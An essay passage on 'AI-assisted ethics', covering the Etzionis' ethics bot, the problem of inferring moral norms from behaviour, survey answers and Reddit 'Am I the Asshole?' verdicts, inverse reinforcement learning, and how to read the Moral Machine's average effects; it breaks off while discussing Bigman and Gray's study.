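# AI-assisted ethics: using machine analysis to find out which moral norms people hold

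## What the proposal is and where it came from

AI-assisted ethics is the proposal to use computer analysis of people's conduct and moral judgements to find out which moral norms they hold, so that people can know those norms better and machines can act on them. The name comes from a 2016 article, "AI assisted ethics", by Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI. Their central idea was an "ethics bot", a program that would work out a person's moral preferences from records of what they do and pass those preferences on to their car, thermostat or financial software.

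The Etzionis started from driverless cars. A car that learns from experience makes choices its programmers did not specify, and some of those choices are moral. The law already settles many of them, such as whether to stop at a stop sign, whatever the car's owner thinks. It leaves many others open, and *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017) mentions whether the car should stop for a hitchhiker and whether it should buy the cheapest petrol or the least polluting. The law settles some choices only in part. Drivers must yield to pedestrians, but a considerate driver keeps well clear of them while another gets as close as the law allows. A companion piece, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016), traces the division to the community, which enforces some values by law (the bans on murder and theft) and leaves others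 to each person (whether to give to charity or donate an organ). The ethics bot deals only with what the law leaves to each person.

That limit is also their answer to the obvious worry about an owner who likes to speed past schools. The law forbids this, so the decision isn't left to the bot. They argue that society has judged, rightly or wrongly, that whatever the law allows does no significant harm. This seems too quick for new machines, since they may be unregulated only because no legislature has considered them yet.

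### Polls and menus

One way to choose which moral norms to build into a machine would be to poll the community and use whatever norms it holds. The Etzionis objected that people belong to several communities at once, with different values, and that people who agree in general terms tend to disagree about the details. Many people want to protect the environment, for example, but they disagree about whether a car should idle at a stop sign, which is the kind of question a programmer needs answered. Poll results also vary with the wording, the order of the questions, the place and the interviewer, and answers differ even when the same interviewer asks the same people the same question twice. The Etzionis conceded that some kind of polling might be unavoidable for machines that serve a whole community, such as cameras that scan public spaces for uncivil behaviour.

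The problem with repeated questions is more serious than they allowed. If a person's answer changes from one week to the next, the cause may be a clumsy question. But the person may also have no settled view, in which case a better method wouldn't find one either.

Another way would be to let each owner set the machine by hand, as Tesla let drivers choose how far to stay behind the car in front. But owners would face too many choices. The Etzionis noted in 2016 that Facebook's five main privacy settings already drew complaints, and that a Google representative had spoken of offering up to a hundred. An owner would have to work through similar settings for every smart device in the house. The Etzionis' 2017 article added evidence from retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology that most people keep the default setting, even when the choice is a plain yes or no.

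Ten years on, people do set limits by hand, at least for software that acts under their own accounts. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied 73,093 Reddit posts by users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They used a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to label each post with the human value at stake and the part of the agent it concerned. The values clustered around conditions that users set before the agent started work, such as what it could access, what it cost and when it had to ask. Posts about what the agent delivered mostly described the value as met, while posts about supervising it mostly described the value as unmet. People who install OpenClaw and write about it on Reddit are hardly typical owners, and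 several of the values in the study, such as affordability, are not moral. Still, the study gives the Etzionis some support, because it shows that people who set these limits by hand find managing them a burden.

### The ethics bot

The bot would first gather many thousands of records of one person's acts from the public internet and the person's own computers and devices. The Etzionis wanted records of acts because they thought conduct reveals more than words. From these records the bot would infer the person's moral preferences, much as advertising software infers what someone might buy. In the Etzionis' example, a person buys recycled paper, drives a Prius, prefers local food, never buys Styrofoam cups and gives money to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation. The bot infers that this person places a high value on protecting the environment. It then instructs the person's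 driverless car to use only environmentally friendly fuel, run the air conditioning only when the temperature is high, and turn off the engine at stops.

Nothing in those records concerned air conditioning. To get from shopping to driving, the 2016 article openly assumes that people bring the same basic values to different pursuits, so that one profile will serve for shopping, driving and volunteering. The bot needs this assumption because a program that could only repeat recorded choices would be no use in a new situation. The Etzionis offered less support for it than for any other part of the proposal. Plenty of people give to the Sierra Club and drive with the air conditioning on without seeing a connection between the two.

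Since people's preferences change, the bot would update its profile at regular intervals, and the owner could override the bot at any time. The owner could also tell it in advance to resist an override, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast. For instance, the bot could refuse to hand over the car while the owner was in a fit of road rage.

Updating a profile is harder if the machine also influences its owner. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes, for each simulated user, between the values the user currently holds and the AI assistant's inferred model of those values. In the simulation, using the assistant can itself change what the user values. A close match between a profile and its owner's values could then mean that the assistant inferred them well, or that the owner's values have drifted towards the profile.

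The Etzionis thought that a simple ethics bot already existed in the Nest thermostat. It monitored a household for a week to learn how warm or cool its members liked their home, then used a motion sensor to save energy when everyone was out. More than a million people had used it by 2017. It met both of the Etzionis' requirements because it assessed people's preferences and applied them to the controls. They considered it relevant to morals because it lets people with different values run their homes in a more or less environmentally conscious way.

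The answer is weak because the thermostat works equally well whether someone keeps the house cool to protect the climate, to save money, or because they like wearing jumpers. The 2016 article reports that when Nest chose greener temperatures within two degrees of what people wanted, many of them rejected the setting. Much of what the device had learned seems to have been about comfort. The thermostat is good evidence that a machine can learn a habit and act on it, but not that it can learn a norm. In 2017 the Etzionis themselves called ethics bots a research agenda and pointed out that even programs for recommending films and books were still works in progress.

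Some later systems build the profile from a questionnaire. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) describes one such system, personal software that mediates between people and automated systems. "Soft ethics", a term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, covers what people ought to do beyond obeying the law, so the proposal separates law from ethical preferences as the Etzionis did.

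Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, apply the same division to a robot that guides people around a shopping centre. Each user's profile ranks considerations such as "give precedence to elderly people" from 1 to 5, and a request's score is the sum of the ranks that apply to it. Suppose Alice, who has a small child with her and is in a hurry, wants the bathroom, and Bob, who is elderly, wants the pharmacy. Using Alice's ranks, her request scores 4 + 3 = 7 and Bob's scores 2. Using Bob's ranks, her request scores 5 + 3 = 8 and his scores 4. Alice's request scores higher under both profiles, so the robot stays with her. In simulation, the robot's decisions consistently matched the profiles and took no more than 1.5 seconds. This tests the last step, from profile to action, but not the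 harder matter of whether a profile accurately describes its user.

### Three aims

The ethics bot has several uses, which later work often fails to distinguish. It describes which norms a person holds. It can also help the person know those norms, as the Etzionis intended when they suggested that people use their bots for self-assessment. It also guides machines.

A system can do one of these jobs well and another badly. The thermostat guides a machine without describing any norm. A statistical model might predict someone's verdicts very accurately but be too complicated to teach them anything. An accurate description might also include a prejudice, which would be worth knowing about but bad to pass on to a car. So the evidence needed to support a system depends on the job. A description should fit judgements that were not used to build the model. An aid to self-knowledge should leave people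 understanding themselves better. A machine's guidance has to produce conduct that is acceptable to other people as well as the owner.

The proposal rests on an older distinction between descriptive and normative claims. A descriptive claim is about what people do, judge or accept, such as that most drivers in this town think it wrong to pass close to a cyclist. A normative claim is about what ought to be done, such as that drivers ought to give cyclists room. Data about people support descriptive claims. To turn those claims into an instruction for a machine, someone has to add a normative premise, such as that a machine ought to act as its owner would approve. The Etzionis took their premise from libertarian politics, in which each person defines the good for themselves.

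### Judgements, preferences and norms

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, choice or policy is right, wrong, better or worse. A moral norm is a general standard the person accepts about what should be done, which would explain many of their judgements. For example, if someone thinks it is wrong to open a flatmate's post and wrong to read a partner's messages, a norm of respecting other people's privacy would explain both judgements.

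Computer scientists more often speak of moral preferences. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a person's views about the right thing to do when the choice could seriously harm others. In one example, a participant decides which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Both would gain 25 years of life. Patient A has waited five years, has three elderly dependants and works ten hours a week; patient B has waited one year, has no elderly dependants and works thirty hours a week. The researchers assume that the participant gives every patient *x* a score *u*(*x*), and chooses *x* over *x′* exactly when *u*(*x*) > *u*(*x′*). They try to recover *u*, or something close enough to mimic the participant's choices. The participant need not be a utilitarian, because the score can reflect whatever sways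 them, including a patient's past misbehaviour.

A moral preference in this sense can fail to be a norm. Suppose a man on a community garden's committee has to choose which of two applicants gets the last free plot. He picks a newcomer over a woman who has waited two years, and he would do the same tomorrow. His reason is that the newcomer reminds him of his brother. He doesn't accept any standard that awards plots to people who resemble his relatives, and if somebody pointed out the reason, he would be embarrassed and change his vote. Yet the question was a moral one, his answer was sincere, and a model fitted to his choices would treat it like any other.

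*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises this difficulty about the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare. Researchers inferred from the answers how much utility people attached to saving a young person rather than an old one, or a female rather than a male. But visitors may have been answering from personal desires and prejudices rather than from the commitment to equality or justice that one would want to build into a car.

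Research on economic games uses "moral preference" in a stronger sense. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) defines it as a preference for following one's personal norms, meaning internal standards of right and wrong, over and above the money at stake. Part of the evidence is a game in which a player can lie to a partner to earn both of them the same extra amount. Everyone would lie if people cared only about their own and others' payoffs, but a significant proportion tell the truth. The two usages are easy to confuse, but a moral preference in this sense involves a norm by definition, whereas in the computer scientists' sense it still has to be shown that a norm lies behind the choices.

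### A person's own norms and other people's

"Norm" is ambiguous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses it for a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which a person can know without accepting. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) divide social norms into descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what others approve of. Neither is the same as a standard that a person accepts.

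Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, offers a way to tell them apart. People follow a social norm on condition that others do, so "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues. Allegiance to a moral norm tends not to depend on others, and a soldier cannot excuse an atrocity by pointing out that the whole unit joined in. Bicchieri, a philosopher, grants that the line may not be sharp. Her terms for the beliefs involved correspond roughly, as Capraro and Perc note, to those of the psychologists:

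| What the person believes | Psychologists' term | Bicchieri's term |
|---|---|---|
| This is right, or wrong | personal norm | personal normative belief |
| Others approve, or disapprove, of this | injunctive norm | normative expectation |
| Others do this | descriptive norm | empirical expectation |

People can be badly mistaken about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A program that learned from these estimates would attribute to landlords a reluctance that none of those interviewed had expressed.

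Conduct can mislead in a similar way. Cialdini and his co-authors put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital car park that had no bins, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. When the researchers had covered the floor with litter, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when visitors had just seen someone else drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor. There is no reason to think that people who arrived on a dirty day disapproved of littering any less, so a record of one visit would tell us more about the floor than about the visitor's norms. According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, a 2021 replication also found that the state of the surroundings affects littering. In the replication, even a single piece of litter could lead people to add their own,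 whereas the 1990 study had found slightly less littering in that case, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers disagree about how far people act on their own norms. Bicchieri reports that personal beliefs, even about honesty, tend to be uncorrelated with behaviour, and that what people think their group believes is a better predictor. Capraro and Perc conclude that personal norms best explain unselfish choices in one-off anonymous games. Much of the difference may depend on whether choices are public. In one experiment Capraro and Perc review, people dividing a sum of money received advice about what others would think right, and became more generous only when their choices were public. If that holds outside the laboratory, a secret donation is better evidence of a person's own norms than a public one.

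Finding out which norms people hold takes several steps. Researchers first choose what to treat as evidence and, if they plan to ask questions, design cases for people to judge. They then fit a model to one person's judgements and test whether it reflects a norm or only a regularity in the answers. If a machine serves many people, someone has to combine their norms into a single rule. The result can then be used to show people which norms they hold or to tell a machine what to do.

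## Choosing the evidence: conduct, answers or written judgements

A program can learn about someone's moral norms from what they do, from their answers to set questions, or from judgements they have written for other purposes. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) lists several ways to collect such evidence. A system might survey its user, watch the user's choices, compare those choices with other people's, or make recommendations and let the user correct them.

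### The case for deeds

The Etzionis preferred conduct because interviews and questionnaires record only what people say about themselves. Attitudes correlate poorly with behaviour, and people have trouble putting their preferences into words. In the Etzionis' example, someone claims to attend church regularly, but the ethics bot would detect that they often played golf during services and parked at the church only a few times a year. A user might also learn from the bot that they had given less to charity over ten years than they thought.

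This is a good argument when the question is about conduct. If a survey asks how often people go to church, a record of what they do will be more accurate than their answers. But while the bot's record corrects the golfer's account of his Sundays, it doesn't show whether he thinks he ought to be in church. He may think so every Sunday and play golf anyway, or he may see nothing wrong with missing a service and claim to attend because his neighbours would approve.

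Conduct can also look more principled than it is. The Prius owner in the Etzionis' example may have wanted to spend less on petrol, or bought the same model as last time, or liked what the car suggested about its driver. The Etzionis could reply that the bot never relies on one purchase, and that the owner's other purchases and donations point the same way but can't be explained by a wish to save on petrol. That reply helps, but a wish for status might still explain all of these choices if the owner's friends admire them.

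The reply doesn't cover people who break norms they accept. O'Neill and her colleagues describe Flora, a diner who might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian and then order the roast beef sandwich because she can't resist it. A bot that had only her order as evidence would infer that she has no objection to eating meat. O'Neill and her colleagues include falling short of one's own values among the problems a person might want a machine to help with. A program that assumes people always act on their values can't give that help, because it would never recognise that someone had fallen short.

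### Values and errors

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty of inferring a mental state from data that record only behaviour. Its example is a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has been buying Doritos in small bags because he knows he will finish whatever is in front of him. The pantry detects that the Doritos run out and orders larger bags. Its predictions of what he eats improve, but it gets worse at giving him what he wants, and more data of the same kind would only make those predictions more certain.

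Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the strikes that umpires call fill a shorter, wider oval. A program trained on their calls would learn the oval. Anyone can see the gap between the calls and the rule because the rule is written down, but for moral norms there is usually no rule book to compare conduct with.

Kleinberg and colleagues discuss an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, Feed ranked posts by White users' Black friends and Black users' White friends systematically lower. In India, it did the same to posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends. When the auditors asked users which posts they wanted to see, the users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends didn't show the same bias, and people choose friends more deliberately than they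 scroll, which suggests that users weren't just giving the respectable answer. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. So Feed had probably learned a reflexive bias that many of its users would disown. An ethics bot trained on the same clicks could attribute a racial preference to its owner and pass it on to the owner's other machines.

Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest two partial remedies. The first is to compare quick acts, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end, and to be suspicious when they differ. For an ethics bot, this would mean trusting a planned donation more than an impulse purchase. The second is to ask a small sample of people what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the result to similar people who weren't asked. Both remedies seem sensible, but they assume that people's deliberate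 choices show what they really want. That is usually right, but it is less clear for someone who helps a stranger without thinking and would have found an excuse not to if they had had time to think.

No amount of data about behaviour can supply this assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by two things. A reward function *R* scores how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns those values into conduct, and contains all the person's errors and biases. The person's conduct *π* is then

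*π* = *p*(*R*).

An observer sees a person's conduct, *π*, and wants to infer the reward function, *R*, that represents the person's values. But any conduct is compatible with any reward function, because some planner (a rule that turns a reward function into conduct) produces *π* no matter what *R* is. So even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation is consistent with every possible set of values.

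The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and most of the paper is about why this fails. Suppose a commuter walks past a charity collector every morning without giving. Here are four explanations:

- She sees no reason to give and acts accordingly.
- She thinks she ought to give, but she is always late and forgets.
- She values nothing at all and walks past mechanically.
- She wants above all to give, and always does the opposite of what she wants.

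The second is the kind of explanation people give for one another's conduct, but it is more complicated than the first or the third because it has to specify when she forgets and how badly. The fourth is no better than the first, but we can't rule it out on grounds of simplicity. If a planner *p* and values *R* fit someone's conduct, then −*p* and −*R* fit it equally well and take only a little longer to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove that absurd explanations are among the shortest, given a reasonable programming language, and argue less formally that the explanations people find reasonable are longer.

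To get any further, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People share many of these, since they often agree about one another's motives. Nobody would take the fourth explanation of the commuter seriously, and the practical difficulty is choosing between the first two. An observer might check whether she gives on days when she has time to spare. If she does, the second explanation looks better, but only if people act more in line with their values when they aren't rushed. I accept that for most commuters, but it is an assumption about people that the record of her mornings doesn't contain. So an observer needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake just to describe what the commuter values, well before anyone asks what a machine ought to do.

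### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward for each outcome and the program learns which behaviour earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for rewards that would make it the best choice, or close to it. To allow for mistakes, researchers often assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*v*), where *v* is its value to the person. This means that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. But Flora's weakness for roast beef causes repeated errors in one direction, which can lead the method to infer the wrong rewards.

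In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use the technique to recover a "value system", the weight someone gives to each of several named values. Their method first learns what each value means in a given setting from experts' comparisons of how much two courses of action promote it. It then learns a person's weights from their behaviour.

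Their running example is a driver who has two routes and cares about efficiency (less time) and sustainability (less fuel). Efficiency counts twice as much:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, which is slower but uses less fuel. This driver gives efficiency more weight than the environment, but in this case the fuel saving was large enough to outweigh the lost time. Someone who saw only the choice might wrongly conclude that the driver puts the environment first. To find the weights, the program guesses a set, predicts how a driver with those weights would behave, and adjusts the guess until the prediction matches the real behaviour.

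Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. Some were firefighters who balanced professional caution against saving as many lives as possible, and the program recovered the weight they gave to each almost exactly. Others were drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who gave different weights to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced every driver's routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. Roads that saved time also tended to save fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

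This is the same problem as with the Prius, but here the right answer is known. The program inferred that a driver who cared nothing for sustainability was mildly green. Watching for longer wouldn't have helped, because the researchers had given the program the driver's complete pattern of choices rather than a sample. The estimated weights would do well enough to steer a car around that network. When the researchers compared random pairs of routes, including bad ones the driver would never take, the estimated weights agreed with the true ones about 95% of the time. But they describe the driver wrongly, and they could mislead a car on roads where the fastest route isn't the most fuel-efficient.

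The simulated agents' values were also unusually easy to infer from their conduct. The agents were never tempted or forgetful, and they let other considerations decide only when their values ranked options equally. The researchers have tried a related method on real data about one-off choices, but not yet on sequences of real decisions. So far, the technique has been shown to imitate only agents that live up to their values, and people who don't are harder to imitate.

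### Answers to set questions

An easy way to find out whether the Shanghai driver cares about fuel is to offer a choice between two routes that are equally fast and comfortable but differ in fuel use. The main advantage of asking is that a researcher can separate considerations that usually go together, change one detail while keeping the others fixed, and put the same case to everybody. The researcher can also ask about cases that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

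Researchers can also ask people what is right, which is different from asking what they would do. Flora can answer that eating beef is wrong and order it anyway. Her answer is poor evidence of what she will have for lunch, but it may be correct about which norms she accepts, and inferring those norms from her lunch would mislead us. The Etzionis' complaint that attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour is therefore much weaker when the aim is to find out which norms people accept.

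But participants' answers have no real consequences. Picking an imaginary route exposes no one to exhaust, and participants can choose the answer that makes them look good, to themselves as well as to the researcher. The cases are often remote from ordinary life too. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* that psychologists' scenarios often involve extremes such as murder and incest, and that much of the research concerns strangers about whom participants know almost nothing. In the everyday dilemmas they collected, about 80% of the accounts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as with a mother, a boyfriend or a manager. Whether it is wrong to refuse someone a loan may well depend on whether she is your sister. A researcher could collect a hundred consistent answers about strangers from a participant and still learn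 little about how that participant thinks they should treat their family.

### Written judgements: "Am I the Asshole?"

The accounts came from "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on the discussion site Reddit where users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, usually in a standard abbreviation, and explain it. They may blame the poster, the other side, everyone or no one. The forum appeals to researchers because the conflicts are real, or at least presented as real, and the verdicts come with reasons. Reasons can help to distinguish a norm from a mere reaction, although people may also make them up afterwards to justify a verdict they reached by instinct.

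Yudkin and colleagues analysed 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from April 2018 to July 2021. Three of the researchers read about 400 posts to draw up a list of dilemma types, which they refined on further posts until they had 29. The team then had 1,227 people sort 5,090 posts into these types and used the results to train a language model, which sorted the rest. They also scored each post for condemnation, the share of verdicts that blamed the poster, and gave more weight to verdicts that other users had endorsed.

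The most common type, found in 44% of posts, was doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Failing to do what the other person wanted or expected appeared in 24%. Posters seem to have worried about such failures more than they needed to, because only 24% of the verdicts in those cases went against them, compared with 31% across all posts. Verdicts went against posters most often for cheating (45%), deliberate dishonesty (43%) and passing judgement on other people (43%), all of which ranked above intentional harm (39%).

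The forum's ranking of lying as worse than harm reflects the quarrels people bring to it as well as the norms of those who judge them. Posters bring cases they are unsure about, and someone who had done serious harm on purpose would have little to be unsure about, so the harms on the forum are probably mild. Yudkin and his co-authors make the same point. A set question could compare a lie with a similarly serious injury, but nobody has matched the cases in a collection of posts, so the ranking does not show that forum users think lying is worse than hurting people.

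The researchers also checked whether the forum is unusual. They asked 510 people, chosen to match the US census, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong, and had a second group judge the answers. Across the 29 types of dilemma, frequency in these answers correlated at 0.73 with frequency on Reddit, and the second group's judgements of wrongness correlated at 0.68 with Reddit's condemnation. Agreement was looser on single posts. The verdicts of the people who had sorted the 5,090 posts correlated at 0.59 with Reddit's, though some scatter is to be expected with only about three of these readers per post. The forum therefore seems a fair guide to which kinds of conduct Americans worry about and blame, but it is less reliable on any particular quarrel.

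It is a poor guide to any particular person. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), a study of whether commenters judge members of their own group differently, could use only verdicts from people whose age and gender were known. That left 126,716 comments by 18,111 commenters, about seven each. The ethics bot was supposed to work from many thousands of records of one person, and seven verdicts on unrelated quarrels wouldn't reveal much.

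Counting verdicts can obscure even the group's view. Researchers have often reduced each post to the majority's verdict or that of the most popular comment, which makes a 51–49 split look like agreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instead keeps the full spread of verdicts for 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and scores agreement on each from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (consensus). About half of comments give no verdict, according to *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025). A count of verdicts leaves out these commenters, some of whom may have thought the case too unclear to judge.

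### Judging in company

Commenters on the forum can read other people's verdicts before writing their own. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested how much knowing what others think affects people's judgements. They chose 135 dilemmas, with 54,827 verdicts in total, from the 102,998 posts that Nguyen and colleagues had sorted by subject in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, some saw how certain each side had sounded, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged the same dilemmas again.

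Some participants were shown the percentages on each side of a case, with no arguments or new facts. Seeing this division of opinion tripled the share of judgements in which participants changed their verdict or became less confident, from 5.3% in the control group to 15.9%. The share was 27.3% for those who found themselves in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Among participants who could become more confident, 25.9% did so after seeing the percentages, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

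Most judgements did not change, so these people were not simply following the crowd. Changing one's mind can also be reasonable, because learning that most people disagree can be a good reason to think again. Still, a verdict posted under two hundred others partly reflects what those others said. The experiment measured only immediate reactions to a short summary, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to know how strong the effect is on the forum itself, where people also read one another's arguments. A researcher who wants to know what one person thinks can avoid the problem by recording that person's verdict before showing them anyone else's, as the experiment did in its first step.

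The forum has other gaps. Its users write in English, and 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29. Posts must ask for a judgement, which favours conflicts that leave some room for doubt, and readers usually hear only one side. The word "asshole" also encourages users to judge the poster's character when the question may be whether a single act was wrong. Researchers narrow the material further. Yudkin and his co-authors dropped posts with fewer than five comments. Chen's group required at least fifty verdicts and left out distressing topics such as death, race and sex. The remaining posts are good evidence of how people judge rudeness, weddings and unpaid rent, but they show little about how people judge more serious matters.

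The three kinds of evidence work best together. Researchers can use written judgements to find considerations that may matter to people, then set questions to test each one separately, and records of conduct to check whether people act on their answers.

| Question | Most suitable evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What does this person usually do? | Records of conduct | Mistaking a habit for a norm |
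| Which of two considerations matters to this person, when the two usually go together? | Answers to set questions | Answers that cost nothing, about unrealistic cases |
| Does this person fall short of a norm they accept? | Conduct and answers together | A wrong assumption about which of the two is the error |
| What moral problems come up in daily life, and what reasons do people give? | Written judgements | Unrepresentative cases, and verdicts influenced by other people's |

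## Designing the cases people judge

Suppose a hospital wants to know how people think it should choose between two patients who need the same kidney. A researcher first lists features that vary between patients, such as age or years on the waiting list, and gives each feature a few possible values. A computer then creates two patients by choosing a value for each feature at random. Participants see the two patients side by side and choose which one should get the kidney. Researchers call this a pairwise comparison, and each participant may make dozens.

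The random draw lets set questions separate considerations that usually go together. If the computer draws age and health independently, the old patients in the survey are about as healthy as the young ones, so health can't explain why participants pass over the old patients.

Market researchers have used this method, called conjoint analysis, since the early 1970s. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto explain in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* that it requires participants to give the same answer to a pair wherever it comes in the survey and whichever option is on the left. Shuffling the order and the sides lets researchers check this by comparing answers to early and late questions, or to left-hand and right-hand options, though shuffling doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

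Some random combinations of traits make no sense. In an experiment on which immigrants the United States should admit, Hainmueller and his co-authors gave every hypothetical doctor and research scientist at least two years of college, and used fleeing persecution as a reason for immigrating only with countries where that was plausible. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would judge the combinations left out.

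### The Moral Machine

The best-known study of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare. In each case, the car's brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

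The crashes differ on nine factors. Six concern the characters: whether they are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve to spare them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session consists of 13 crashes in shuffled order, two for each of the six character factors and one that is entirely random. Excluding the random ones, about 26 million crashes are possible.

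According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the computer builds a crash scenario about age by picking a number from one to five and drawing that many pairs of characters. Each pair has a younger and an older person of the same gender, such as a boy and a man, or a woman and an elderly woman. The younger ones go into one group and the older ones into the other, so the groups match in size and gender. The computer then randomly chooses which group the car will hit if it stays on course, who is in the car, and what the crossing signals show.

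Respondents worldwide most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who cross legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, and pedestrians rather than passengers. Their preference for letting the car stay on course was very weak.

### What the 0.49 measures

Awad and his co-authors report that the probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. The figure is an average marginal component effect, a measure that Hainmueller and his co-authors proposed. To calculate it in principle, take one complete crash and hold everything fixed except the age of one group. Compare how likely participants are to spare that group when it is young and when it is old. Do the same for every other crash, and average the differences:

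effect of age = Σ *p*(*s*) × [Pr(spare | young, *s*) − Pr(spare | old, *s*)]

Here *s* is the combination of all other features of the crash, including who is in the other group; *p*(*s*) is how often the design produces that combination; and Σ means adding up over all combinations. Researchers can't show every crash to every participant, but because the computer assigns the features at random, they can estimate the effect by comparing how often participants spared young groups and old groups overall, reweighting where the design shows some combinations more often than others.

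In the age crashes, participants always had to choose whether to spare a younger group or an older one. The probabilities of sparing each group therefore add up to about 1. Since they differ by 0.49, they are about 0.745 and 0.255, so participants spared the younger group in roughly three-quarters of these crashes.

It is tempting to conclude that 49% of people, or perhaps 74.5%, hold a norm of putting the young first. Neither follows, because very different populations would produce the same figure:

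| Population | Share who favour the young | How often the young are spared |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone favours the young, but other factors outweigh age in 25.5% of crashes | 100% | 74.5% |
| Some always spare the young and the rest always spare the old | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Some always spare the young and the rest ignore age | 49% | 49% + half of 51% = 74.5% |

A visitor who completed one session judged only two crashes designed to test age, too few to tell which of these groups they belong to. Even someone who spared the young both times might be following a norm about years of life left, in which case they would no longer favor a child who was terminally ill.

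The average can even point the opposite way from what most people prefer, as *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) showed for elections. Suppose 60% of people favour the old, but only as a tie-breaker. In four crashes out of five they decide on other grounds, which favour each group equally often, so they spare the old in 60% of crashes and the young in 40%. The other 40% of people always spare the young. The young then survive in 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 100% = 64% of crashes, an effect of +0.28 in their favour, although most people favour the old. The average reflects how strongly people feel as well as which group they favour. This makes it useful for predicting how a feature will affect a candidate's vote share, but it doesn't measure how many people accept a norm.

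The figure also depends on which crashes the designers include. The main analysis used no crashes that set one young group against another, or one old group against another. Awad and his co-authors calculate that giving such crashes equal weight would halve the effect. When both groups are young, participants spare each of them half the time on average. The rate at which participants spare the young would therefore fall to the average of 74.5% and 50%, about 62%, and the rate for the old would rise to about 38%. The gap would shrink from 0.49 to about 0.245, even though participants' preferences would be the same.

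### Letting people choose equality

The Moral Machine doesn't let people choose to treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this omission produced some of its main findings. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each feature. About half had to choose which group to kill and which to save, while the others could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally.

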